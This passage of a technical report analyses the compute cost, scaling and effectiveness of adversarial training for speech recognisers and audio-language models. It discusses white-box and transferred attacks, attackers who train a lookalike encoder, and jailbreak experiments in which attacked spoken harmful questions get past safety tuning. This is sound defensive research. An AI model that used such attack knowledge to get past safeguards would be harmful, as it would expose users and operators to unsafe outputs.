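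Some of the questions could come from a broad benchmark such as MMAU, which covers speech, music and environmental sounds. Its overall score would not be enough, because a gain on noisy recordings could hide a loss in recognising voices. The language model can also hide losses by guessing from the words. "I can't believe you did this to me" suggests anger even without the speaker's tone, so the recordings for emotion should use the same neutral sentences spoken in several moods.

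A language model may also make little use of the acoustic information it receives, so both encoders could score equally badly even if one had lost a great deal of that information. Small classifiers trained directly on the two encoders' outputs, as in SUPERB, would reveal such a loss. They take much less compute to train than an adapter, so a developer could run that comparison first.

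## Training compute

Nafez and colleagues found that standard adversarial fine-tuning took about seven times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and TransferBreaker took more than twelve times as long. Nearly all the extra time goes into computing the attacks. Developers can save much of it by using fewer attack steps or reusing stored perturbations, but cutting the attack to a single step left two speaker recognisers almost defenceless.

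### Counting passes through the network

Most of a network's compute goes into multiplying large matrices. In a forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by its weights. The backward pass needs two more multiplications per layer, each about the same size as the first. One passes the gradient back to the layer below, and the other computes the gradient for the weights. If each of the three multiplications counts as one unit of compute, an ordinary training step takes three units.

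An attack step costs only 2, because the attack changes the recording and not the weights, so it can skip the weight gradients. With $K$ attack steps, one training pass on the clean recording and one on the perturbed recording, the total is

$$3 + 2K + 3$$

Ten attack steps bring this to 26, or 8.7 times the cost of ordinary training.

TransferBreaker uses more compute because half of its attacks use two models. An attack on the public model alone takes 20 units of compute, while the hybrid attack takes 40 because it needs gradients from both models at every step, so the average is 30. The two training passes add 6, and the public encoder's forward pass for the matching term adds about 1. The total is 37 units, or 12.3 times ordinary training.

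The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a simpler rule, that training with $T$ attack steps takes $T+1$ times as much compute, or 11 times for ten steps. The rule counts every attack step as a full training step and leaves out the clean pass. It fits a program that computes the weight gradients during the attack and then discards them, which is an easy mistake to make.

### Measured time and memory

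Nafez and colleagues timed training on about 30 hours of Polish speech, using a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Each batch had four recordings for Whisper-medium and eight for wav2vec 2.0. Times are in hours per epoch, and memory is peak use in GB.

| Training | Count | Whisper-medium, time | Whisper-medium, memory | wav2vec 2.0, time | wav2vec 2.0, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
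| Ordinary | 1 | 0.42 | 17.2 | 0.14 | 18.1 |
| Standard adversarial | 8.7 times | 2.91 (6.9 times) | 18.9 | 1.00 (7.1 times) | 18.4 |
| TransferBreaker | 12.3 times | 5.20 (12.4 times) | 21.7 | 1.80 (12.9 times) | 19.3 |

Over the full four epochs, Whisper-medium needs 1.7 hours of ordinary fine-tuning, 11.6 hours of standard adversarial fine-tuning or 20.8 hours of TransferBreaker.

Standard adversarial fine-tuning is faster than the count predicts, probably because some work happens once per batch however many attack steps there are. The program has to load the audio and update the weights, for instance. If this fixed work takes as long as $o$ forward passes, the multiplier for Whisper-medium is

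$$\frac{26 + o}{3 + o} = 6.9$$

which gives an $o$ of about 0.9, or nearly a quarter of an ordinary step. That seems plausible.

The same overhead would put TransferBreaker at 9.8 times the ordinary training time, but the measured figure was 12.4. The close match between its count and its measured time therefore looks like a coincidence. Something the count leaves out must slow it down, perhaps switching between two models and combining their gradients. Nafez and colleagues don't break the times down, so it's hard to say whether a more efficient implementation would be faster.

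Adversarial training increases memory use much less than training time. The attack steps run one after another and can reuse the same memory, so standard adversarial fine-tuning adds only 1.7 GB for Whisper-medium and 0.3 GB for wav2vec 2.0. TransferBreaker also keeps the public model in memory, but that model's weights stay fixed, so it needs no memory for weight updates. Training Whisper-medium with TransferBreaker still leaves only about 2 GB free on this card, so a somewhat larger model would need smaller batches or a card with more memory.

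After training, the model has the same number of weights as before and runs at the same speed. The developer can then discard TransferBreaker's copy of the public model.

Testing takes extra compute. A white-box test of one model, using the fifty-step attack on about four hours of speech, takes as much compute as 400 forward passes over an hour of audio. That is more than the model's ordinary fine-tuning, where four epochs on 30 hours take the equivalent of 360 passes. The 1,000-step attack that Nafez and colleagues ran as a check takes about 22 times as much compute as the fine-tuning. Testing with attacks on the public model takes less, because a developer can compute them once and reuse them on every candidate model.

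### Fewer attack steps

The table gives the count for several cheaper schedules, relative to ordinary training of all the weights.

| Schedule | Count | Evidence on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 8.7 times | Speech |
| Ten steps with adapters | 8.0 times | Speech, without a comparison to full fine-tuning |
| Three steps | 4.0 times | Speech, without a comparison to ten steps |
| Ten steps on the public model, stored and reused | 3.7 times | Speech, for the attacks but not the storage |
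| One step | 2.7 times | Speech, with conflicting results |
| "Free" training | about 1 | Images only |

Attack time grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. In *A2* (2022), a study of image classifiers, attacks of 1, 10 and 20 steps took 20, 147 and 288 seconds. Given the fixed work estimated above, using three attack steps should reduce Whisper-medium's time per epoch from 2.91 hours to about 1.4.

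The effect of this on robustness is less clear. Nafez and colleagues set each step to a quarter of the perturbation budget, so a developer using only three steps would have to make them larger to reach the limit. The study of voice camouflage trained DeepSpeech on three-step attacks but had no ten-step version for comparison. No published speech experiment seems to vary only the number of steps between one and ten, although doing so would take little compute.

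The speech results on single-step training conflict. It gave little or no protection in the speaker recognition experiments of Jati and colleagues and Pal and colleagues. But *MIXPGD* (Huq, Zhang and Hu, 2023) found that it protected a small English recogniser trained on LibriSpeech about as well as multi-step training did. Under a 100-step attack, WER was 40.5% after single-step training, 41.0% after multi-step training and 75.6% without any defence. Clean WER rose by 4.9 points with single-step training and 4.4 with multi-step.

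The perturbation budget probably explains the difference. Huq and colleagues capped the noise at 0.00004, a fiftieth of the 0.002 in the two speaker experiments, though it isn't clear whether their cap applies to the waveform or the spectrogram. When the perturbation is very small, the loss is nearly linear and one step finds almost the worst case, but over a larger perturbation the gradient changes, so a single step can end up far from the worst case. Nafez and colleagues train at 22 dB, which allows noise about 2.5 times the amplitude of that in the speaker experiments, so single-step training would be risky there.

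Image classifiers show a similar pattern. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0% during single-step training, even on its training images. Its remedy is to run PGD on a small batch from time to time and stop training when accuracy collapses. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, avoided the collapse by adding random noise before the single step, and trained three times as fast as with an earlier remedy. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that this method also collapses at larger perturbation budgets. None of these three results comes from speech, but the occasional PGD check takes so little compute that it is worth including in any attempt at single-step training on a recogniser.

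Improving the attack's direction may help more than adding steps. Huq and colleagues' own method adds a second term to the loss that the attack maximises, which measures how far the model's predictions move from those for the clean recording. WER was 29.0% on clean speech and 35.4% under the 100-step attack, both lower than with ordinary multi-step training. They report no training times, and the compute needed for the extra term may offset part of the benefit.

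### Reusing gradients and perturbations

An ordinary training step already computes gradients through nearly the whole network, so extending them to the input adds very little computation. "Free" adversarial training uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It repeats each batch several times, carrying the perturbation over, and cuts the number of epochs by the same factor, so total compute stays close to that of ordinary training.

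The evidence for this method comes from images, and the method isn't well suited to a short fine-tuning run. In a four-epoch run, a developer could repeat each batch at most four times, which would leave a single pass through the data. Each perturbation would get only three or four steps, each computed on slightly different weights. The resulting model would probably be less robust than one from ten-step training, but nobody seems to have tried this on a speech recogniser.

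Storing the perturbations and reusing them in every epoch would also save compute. This normally weakens adversarial training because the model changes and the old perturbations become less effective against it. But Nafez and colleagues attack the frozen public model and start each attack from zero noise, so the same recording should give the same perturbation in every epoch. Computing it once takes 20 units of compute, and four epochs of clean and perturbed training add 24. The total of 44 is 3.7 times the 12 for ordinary training, and the perturbations for 30 hours of speech would take up about 3.5 GB of disk space. Nafez and colleagues don't mention storing them. Doing so would lose no robustness compared with recomputing the attacks, though any training that uses only the public model's attacks leaves a recogniser more exposed to white-box attacks.

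Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, used stored perturbations on a speech tokenizer, which is an encoder followed by a component that converts its vectors into discrete tokens. They first trained it on eight H100 processors, using 96,700 hours of speech with random noise but no attacks. Then they fine-tuned it on 2,000 recordings that they had perturbed in advance with a 500-step attack on several public encoders. A small language model using the tokenizer's vectors scored 62.4 on spoken commands under attack before this fine-tuning and 77.9 after it. Its score fell from 93.0 to 92.7 on clean speech and from 92.9 to 89.3 on speech with random noise.

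That is a large gain for so few recordings, but the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Zhang and colleagues report no attack computed on the finished tokenizer, which is the kind that stored perturbations are least likely to stop. Computing the perturbations was also slow. Each second of audio took 21.8 seconds of processing, so 2,000 recordings of about 12 seconds, the LibriSpeech average, would take around 150 hours on one processor. However, a developer only has to do this once and can split the work across many machines.

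### Adapters and fewer attacks

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. This avoids most of the weight-gradient computation, so a training pass takes about 2 units of compute instead of 3. Attack steps don't compute weight gradients anyway, so ten-step adversarial training falls only from 26 units to 24, a saving of 8%. It therefore takes 12 times as much compute as ordinary LoRA training, a higher multiple than without LoRA.

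Adapters are more useful for saving memory. Ordinary fine-tuning usually stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages for the optimiser, which takes about 12 GB for Whisper-medium. LoRA avoids most of this. Alexos and colleagues used it to train audio-language models with up to 3 billion parameters in the language model on eight 24 GB processors. They didn't compare it with full fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much robustness is lost by using adapters, if any.

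Their larger saving came from attacking very little of the speech. They alternated an epoch of attacks on 4 hours of harmful requests with an ordinary epoch on up to 150 hours of harmless ones. The attacks had 30 steps for the smaller model and 50 for the larger, three to five times as many as Nafez and colleagues use in training. If compute is proportional to the hours of audio, 50 attack steps on 4 hours take about 410 units of compute and the harmless epoch takes 300, so the two together take 2.4 times as much as the harmless epoch alone. If they had attacked all 154 hours, training would have taken around 50 times as much compute as ordinary training. Attacking so little speech works for jailbreaks because the model needs protection only on harmful requests, whereas an attack on transcription can target any recording.

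TransferBreaker saves compute by choosing one of its two attacks at random for each batch. When Nafez and colleagues ran both attacks on every batch instead, training Whisper-medium took 40.5 hours rather than 20.8. WER under transferred attack fell from 24.2% to 23.8%, while clean WER rose from 12.0% to 12.2%. Differences this small may be due to chance, so the extra 19.7 hours of training brought little or no benefit.

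### Fine-tuning a released encoder

Many developers start from an encoder that someone else has trained. *Whisper-AuT* (2026), for example, fine-tunes Whisper's encoder on a mixture of speech and other audio because training an encoder from scratch takes a huge amount of compute.

At the measured speeds, one pass over 1,000 hours of speech with Whisper-medium on an RTX 4090 would take about 14 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 97 hours (four days) with standard adversarial fine-tuning and 173 hours (a week) with TransferBreaker. These projections assume that training time grows in proportion to the hours of speech. All three may be too high, because Whisper pads every clip to 30 seconds, and much of that is padding for the short clips in Common Voice. The measurements also include Whisper's decoder, so training the encoder alone would take less time.

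Adversarial training could take much more compute if the developer trains the encoder inside an audio-language model, because each attack step would run forwards and backwards through a language model with perhaps 7 billion parameters. If the language model is frozen, ordinary training skips most of the weight gradients, so the multiplier approaches 12, as with adapters. Computing the attacks on the encoder's own output, or through a small decoder that the developer discards afterwards, would take less compute.

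### Pretraining on 40 million hours

The largest specific figure a developer has published for an encoder's training data seems to be 40 million hours, in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives about the same figure. Two newer recognisers may have used more, but *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) and *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) give only "tens of millions of hours". *MiMo-Audio* (2025) reports hundreds of millions of hours, but for a whole audio-language model. By comparison, Whisper-large-v3 used 5 million hours, according to *ConvexLLM* (2026).

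With ten attack steps, adversarial pretraining on 40 million hours would cost as much as ordinary pretraining on about 350 million. Turning this into processor time requires the size of the encoder. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on the previous model in the series, gives about 0.6 billion parameters and 12.5 vectors per second of audio. The projection below uses those numbers and is again only arithmetic. It assumes:

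- a single pass over the data, with the same number of training steps for every schedule;
- two operations per parameter for each vector in a forward pass, ignoring the convolutions, the attention between vectors and the decoder used in training;
- 400 trillion operations per second on each H100, or about 40% of its maximum.

| Pretraining | Cost per recording | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
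| Ordinary | 3 | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 4,500 |
| Ten-step attacks on the last 5% of the data | 4.15 on average | 9.0 × 10²¹ | 6,200 |
| Three-step attacks throughout | 12 | 2.6 × 10²² | 18,000 |
| Ten-step attacks throughout | 26 | 5.6 × 10²² | 39,000 |

On 256 processors, ordinary pretraining would take about 18 hours and ten-step adversarial pretraining about six days.

The absolute times are probably too low. By the same count, wav2vec 2.0 ran at about 20 trillion operations per second in the ordinary fine-tuning that Nafez and colleagues timed, well below what an RTX 4090 can do. A large developer would write more efficient code, but might not reach 40% utilization with such a small encoder. The multiplier is more reliable but could also be too low. Standard adversarial fine-tuning was still improving after four epochs, and if adversarial pretraining needed twice as many steps as ordinary pretraining,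 it would take 17 times as much compute.

A developer could also pretrain the encoder normally and use adversarial training only in a final round of fine-tuning. Ten-step adversarial training on 10,000 hours would add 0.2% to the compute of ordinary pretraining on 40 million hours. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on a speech encoder, so it isn't known how much less robust the encoder would be if adversarial training were limited to fine-tuning.

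## Whether the costs shrink with scale

Larger encoders may lose less clean accuracy to adversarial training, but the evidence in speech comes from only four recognisers, and the Arabic results show the opposite. Training on more speech without attacks improves robustness very little. In image classification, adversarial training at a much larger scale has raised clean accuracy considerably, but accuracy is still lower than with ordinary training, and further gains would take enormous amounts of compute.

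A falling error rate is easy to mistake for a falling cost, because ordinary training also improves with scale. Suppose clean WER falls with the number of parameters $N$ towards a floor, which is $E$ for ordinary fine-tuning and $E'$ for adversarial fine-tuning. The clean cost is then

$$C(N) = (E' - E) + \frac{A'}{N^{\alpha'}} - \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

The last two terms vanish as the model grows, leaving only the difference between the floors. If robustness requires giving up useful features, that difference stays above zero at any size. The formula also works with hours of speech in place of parameters. To learn anything about how much adversarial training hurts performance, a researcher therefore has to train models with and without it at every size.

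### Four recognisers

The table shows how much standard adversarial fine-tuning raises the word error rate (WER) on clean speech compared with ordinary fine-tuning, calculated from the WERs that Nafez and colleagues report. The last column divides the mean increase by the mean WER after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Recogniser | Encoder parameters | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic | Mean | Relative cost |
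|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 0.3 billion | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 31% |
| MMS-1B | 1 billion | 3.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 29% |
| Whisper-medium | 0.3 billion | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 22% |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 0.6 billion | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11% |

The two Whisper models are about the same size in total, but the turbo model's encoder is about twice as large. A Transformer encoder block of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights. Whisper-medium's encoder has 24 blocks of width 1,024, or about 302 million weights. The turbo model uses the encoder of Whisper-large-v3, which has 32 blocks of width 1,280, or about 629 million weights. OpenAI made the turbo model faster by cutting the decoder from 32 blocks to 4.

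Between models of the same design, adversarial training degrades performance less on average in the one with the larger encoder. MMS-1B loses less than wav2vec 2.0, and the turbo model loses less than Whisper-medium. The pattern doesn't hold across all four models, since MMS-1B has the largest encoder but the second-largest average drop. MMS-1B and the turbo model also have lower WER under transferred attack than their smaller counterparts, by 3.3 and 5.1 points respectively, so weaker robustness doesn't explain their smaller drops.

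In Arabic, however, MMS-1B loses a point more than wav2vec 2.0, and the turbo model loses half a point more than Whisper-medium. The half point could be chance, but the size effect reverses in one of the three languages, so it is too inconsistent to extrapolate from.

The two Whisper models have almost the same WER after ordinary fine-tuning (15.6% and 15.7%), but Whisper-medium was pretrained on 680,000 hours of speech and Whisper-large-v3 on about 5 million. The extra data, the larger encoder or both could explain why adversarial training harms the larger model less. It is less likely that a large decoder makes up for what the encoder loses, because the turbo model's decoder is small.

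Differences in architecture matter less when comparing wav2vec 2.0 with MMS-1B, since both are nearly all encoder and use CTC, though MMS-1B was pretrained on many more languages. MMS-1B's relative cost is only 2 percentage points lower. If relative cost followed a power law in model size, these two results would give an exponent of about −0.06, and halving the relative cost would take a model some 150,000 times as large. With TransferBreaker, the relative costs are 22% for wav2vec 2.0 and 16% for MMS-1B. The exponent is then about −0.26, and a model 15 times as large would halve the relative cost. Two models are too few to show which exponent is closer to the truth.

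### Larger models without adversarial training

If large recognisers were already harder to attack, adversarial training would have less to correct and might do less damage. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are harder to attack, using ordinarily trained models. It covers 114 kinds of perturbation, including PGD attacks computed separately for each recording and a single perturbation meant to work on every recording. The table gives clean WER on English and the increase under each attack, in points. The attack results are averages over budgets from 10 to 40 dB, so much of the noise was far louder than in the experiments on Common Voice.

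| Model | Parameters | Clean WER | Increase, separate attacks | Increase, single perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-base | 74 million | 9.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| Whisper-medium | 769 million | 7.9 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Whisper-large-v2 | 1,550 million | 8.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 million | 9.7 | 31.1 | 16.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 317 million | 7.7 | 41.0 | 7.0 |

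Separate attacks degrade Whisper-large-v2 by 35 points less than Whisper-base, which has about a twentieth as many parameters. Whisper-medium already shows nearly all of that improvement, and doubling the size again adds only 3 points. Some of the 35-point difference may come from repeated text in Whisper-base's output. The smaller Whisper models do better than the larger ones against the single perturbation.

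Shah and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust in the Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and Parakeet families, but not in HuBERT. A model's design seems to matter more than its size. The wav2vec 2.0 model has a fifth as many parameters as Whisper-large-v2, but its WER rises by 22 points less under separate attacks. Its self-trained version, which also learned from automatic transcripts of further speech, is more accurate on clean recordings but 10 points worse under these attacks.

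All of these models, whatever their size, have a WER of about 40% or more under separate attacks. Scale could still lower the cost of adding a defence, because the penalty would have less to remove from a model with smaller gradients. These results can't confirm that, since none of the models had a defence.

### A thousand hours of Polish

Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, an alternative to using a larger model, left WER under transferred attack near 82%. Nafez and colleagues made a single pass through this speech and measured progress on a separate 10-hour test set at 30 hours and then every 100 hours.

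WER under attack fell by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in speech. At that rate, it would take about 13 more tenfold increases, far more speech than any language has, to reach the 44% that Whisper-medium gets from standard adversarial fine-tuning on 30 hours of Common Voice.

Even those few points may overstate how much the data helped, because the 30-hour result comes from a checkpoint early in a long run rather than a finished model. If the run used the same learning-rate schedule as the main experiments, the rate was still warming up then, and the model had barely begun to adapt.

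Pretraining data shows a similar pattern. Across the models in *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah and colleagues found that the number of training hours had only a minor influence on robustness, so a developer can't expect more speech data to make adversarial training unnecessary. The extra data also improves the undefended baseline, and an adversarially trained model has to improve just as much to keep the gap on clean audio from growing.

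### Scaling laws for image classifiers

No one seems to have published a scaling law for adversarial training in speech. The most thorough one for images comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, attacking each picture with ten PGD steps. To the results they fitted

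$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of training images and $E$ is the loss that remains with unlimited size and data. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good, so ten times as much compute should go into a network about 3 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. With the least realistic images, extra data helped much less, and the best use of compute was a larger network.

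The returns diminish quickly. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network classified 73.7% of attacked images correctly and took over $10^{21}$ operations to train. They predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level would require about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many. Running them on 25,000 H100 processors would take roughly 3,000 years.

This ceiling exists partly because the attacks make some images hard for people to identify too. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed their original class. Some of these plainly showed a different one. If people classified all the other images correctly, human accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling.

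The fitted loss combines performance on clean and attacked images, so it doesn't predict how much accuracy on clean images is lost. The accuracies of the trained networks are a better guide. One with 79 million parameters reached 93.1% on clean images and 71.6% under attack. The best network, trained with more compute, reached 93.7% and 73.7%. Both accuracies rose, but the error rate on clean images fell by less than a tenth.

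The progress is clearer over a longer period. In 2020, Yang and colleagues got 83.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and 93.8% with ordinary training. By 2024, the best robust network had caught up with their ordinarily trained one in clean accuracy. It was trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, compared with the 50,000 that CIFAR-10 provides. This supports the view that much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from poor generalisation, which more data can fix.

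### The gap that remains

Ordinary training also improved in the meantime. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, uses a reference accuracy of 99.44% for CIFAR-10. The best network from Bartoldson and colleagues is 5.8 points behind, which means it makes about 11 times as many errors. This report's speech comparisons use the same model and data in both runs. By that standard, the gap overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the reference network has a different design and training history.

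On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many images of each, the robust models in *VanillaBench* are on average 29.5 points behind the best ordinary one. The gap on ImageNet is smaller. MeanSparse Swin-L, a large robust Transformer, gets 78.8% of clean images right and 62.1% of attacked ones. Its clean accuracy is about 9 points below an ordinary model's 87.8%, while earlier robust models reached 77.0%, about 11 points below.

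Few image experiments isolate model size. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained one family of networks at three sizes, whose clean ImageNet accuracy after ordinary training was 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%. It reports that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by about 10% for the family as a whole. The largest network was less robust than expected when trained with a one-step attack. Training with a two-step attack raised its accuracy under attack from 43.8% to 47.6%. A developer who moves to a larger encoder might likewise find that the training schedule that uses the least compute no longer makes the encoder robust enough.

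*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), a study of vision for robots, gives more reason for optimism. With ordinary training, its most accurate models were a ResNet50 and a Transformer with only 22 million parameters, but adversarial training worked better as models grew, up to 304 million parameters, as expected if robustness takes extra capacity. The adversarially trained models were still significantly less accurate than the best ordinary ones. The paper suggests that even larger Transformers with better training might close this gap entirely, but that goes well beyond its results.

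More training data has a similar effect to greater model size. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned a Transformer with five-step attacks on three image collections, and test error on both clean and attacked images fell as the number of training images grew. The cost in clean accuracy may not have fallen, though, since ordinary training would also have benefited from the extra images.

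### Adversarial compute as a share of pretraining

Developers may care more about whether the defence takes a smaller share of total compute as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured this on language models from the Pythia family, fine-tuned as text classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. It counted the compute, including the search for attacks, needed to reduce the attacks' success rate to 10% while keeping accuracy on unattacked text within 2 points of its starting value.

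The compute needed for the defence grew as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to $N$ when all sizes train on the same text, so the defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

This is the most favourable scaling result for adversarial training, and it limits the loss of clean accuracy. But the result depends on the training attack. With a weaker attack that tried random tokens, no model of any size reached the target, so weakening the attack to save compute could cancel the benefit of scale.

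Spam detection is also far easier to defend than transcription because it requires only one decision between two labels. The attacker's success rate against these models could be cut to 10% with almost no loss of performance on ordinary text, and none of the defended speech recognisers comes close to that. Doubling the epochs of standard adversarial fine-tuning lowered WER under transferred attack by only about 2 points, so more compute on the same 30 hours of data doesn't seem to solve the problem.

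### Where speech may differ

Speech has far fewer labelled examples than the image experiments used. The training portions of Common Voice contain 26.5 hours of Portuguese, 33.0 of Arabic and 36.3 of Polish, and Nafez and colleagues had to add recordings from the Portuguese development set to reach 30 hours. Bartoldson's team overcame a shortage of labelled images by using an image generator. One of their networks trained only on synthetic images and reached 93.3% clean accuracy and 71.7% accuracy under attack.

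The counterpart in speech would be a text-to-speech system, which can produce any number of recordings with known transcripts. Unrealistic voices might limit its value, as unrealistic images did, and languages with little transcribed speech tend to have the worst synthetic voices. Automatic transcripts of real recordings are another option, but the training target would include their errors.

Self-supervised pretraining makes the scaling laws for image models harder to apply to speech encoders. The networks that Bartoldson and colleagues studied started from random weights and were trained on attacks throughout. An encoder such as wav2vec 2.0 has done most of its learning before adversarial training begins, so how much clean performance it loses may depend separately on the amount of speech used in pretraining and the amount used in adversarial training. A formula with a single $D$ can't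 distinguish the two. The Pythia classifiers are the closer parallel because they too were extensively pretrained before any adversarial training.

Long outputs could also change the ceiling. A small drop in loss might stop a decoder from inventing text in many recordings at once, or in none, so WER may not follow the smooth curves that describe image accuracy. Such curves should be easier to fit to the WER of CTC models, which can't keep adding invented text in this way.

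It is also unknown how much of the remaining error in speech comes from attacks that would fool a human listener. The intelligibility score of 0.97 for attacked Polish recordings comes from an algorithm that compares two signals rather than from human transcripts. A listening test with attacks computed on the defended model would show whether perfect robustness is possible at these budgets.

### One encoder family at five sizes

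The original Whisper models would suit an experiment on model size, because OpenAI trained all five on the same 680,000 hours of audio. By the block formula, their encoders have about 7, 19, 85, 302 and 629 million weights, so the largest is nearly 90 times the size of the smallest. The comparison should exclude the later versions of the large model, because they had more training.

A researcher would discard the decoders and give each encoder a new CTC output layer, so that the error rate reflects the encoder. They would then fine-tune each encoder on the same 30 hours of Polish in two separate runs, one ordinary and one using standard adversarial training with ten-step attacks at 22 dB. Testing two weights on the adversarial loss would be better than testing one, because a larger encoder might lose as much clean accuracy as a smaller one but gain more robustness, which could look like no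 improvement at a single setting. The learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each encoder size and each kind of training.

Three repetitions of this experiment, including white-box tests, would take about two weeks on one RTX 4090, not counting the search for learning rates. This estimate is based on measured speeds for Whisper-medium and assumes that time grows in proportion to encoder size. Arabic should be the second language, because the larger encoders lost more there. To study the effect of the amount of data as well, the researcher could make one pass over 300 hours of parliamentary speech, which would take 2.5 times as much training as four passes over 30 hours.

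The range of encoder sizes is wide enough to distinguish between the two exponents that wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B suggest. If adversarial training adds 40% to the smallest encoder's errors, it would add 31% to the largest encoder's errors with an exponent of −0.06, but only 13% with an exponent of −0.26.

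## What the cost buys, and what other defences cost

Adversarial training makes attacks on a recogniser less damaging but doesn't stop them. An attacker who has the model's weights can still push the word error rate of the defended models to between 54% and 62%. In the one detailed experiment on jailbreaks, more than a quarter of the better model's answers under attack were unsafe. Several defences that don't involve training the encoder seem to be more effective and have smaller drawbacks, but in most tests of them the attacker didn't know about the defence.

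### What the attacker knows

The earlier sections mostly gave results for attacks computed on a public model. Nafez and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on the finished Polish and Portuguese models, with the same 27 dB budget. The table gives WER in percent.

| Training and attack | Whisper-medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper-medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
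| Ordinary fine-tuning, transferred attack | 86.7 | 86.2 | 83.6 | 109.9 |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning, white-box attack | 57.0 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 61.6 |
| TransferBreaker, white-box attack | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

They give no white-box results for the ordinarily fine-tuned models. A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a transferred one, so standard adversarial fine-tuning probably lowers WER by at least 26 to 48 points here. By the break-even formula, it would then reduce total errors if 10% to 14% of the audio is adversarial, or perhaps less.

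A transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless to a reader, but it may still help a program that searches for keywords. Suppose a moderation filter looks for a word that the speaker uses three times, and the chance of getting it wrong each time is independent and equal to the WER. At a WER of 57%, the transcript has the word right at least once 81% of the time (1 − 0.57³). At 87%, the chance is 34%. Real errors cluster, and WER also counts inserted words, so this is a rough guide at best.

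Research from 2026 also finds that adversarially trained recognisers have less protection against attacks outside the budget they trained on.

Attackers without the weights may still know a lot about the defence. Nafez and colleagues tested TransferBreaker against attackers with four levels of knowledge, again measuring WER in percent.

| What the attacker has | Whisper-medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper-medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
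|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| Public model and defence method | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Public model, defence method and training data | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| Weights of the defended model | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

Knowing the method helps an attacker most. An attacker who uses it to train a lookalike encoder on other public speech adds 16 to 23 points to the WER. Having the developer's training data adds about 4.5 points more, and having the weights adds another 8 to 9. A developer can keep the data and weights private, but can't rely on keeping a method secret when its code is public.

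TransferBreaker loses most of its advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning against this better-informed attacker. Across three recognisers in Polish and Portuguese, its WER averages 24.0% under attacks from the public model, compared with 37.6% for the standard method. Under attacks from a lookalike, the averages are 43.1% and 45.0%.

All these attacks aim only to make the transcript wrong. Making a recogniser produce a sentence the attacker chose is harder, so the defended models may resist such attacks better than they resist these, but Nafez and colleagues didn't test that.

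### Adversarial training against jailbreaks

The main evidence on adversarial training against jailbreaks comes from Alexos and colleagues. Their model has a 24-layer conformer encoder, a small convolutional module that shortens the sequence of vectors, and a FLAN-T5 language model with 0.8 or 3 billion parameters. They first trained it to transcribe LibriSpeech, then to answer 150 hours of harmless spoken questions that they made with text-to-speech software.

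In the last stage, the model trained for 100 epochs on the alternating schedule, learning to refuse the 4 hours of attacked harmful questions. Alexos and colleagues then ran white-box attacks on each finished model. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to harmful questions under a 50-step attack.

| Last stage of training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 12.1 |
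| Ordinary safety tuning | 7.6 | 48.5 |
| Adversarial, with 25 hours of harmless speech | 25.8 | 18.2 |
| Adversarial, with 50 hours of harmless speech | 33.3 | 60.6 |
| Adversarial, with 150 hours of harmless speech | 19.7 | 71.2 |

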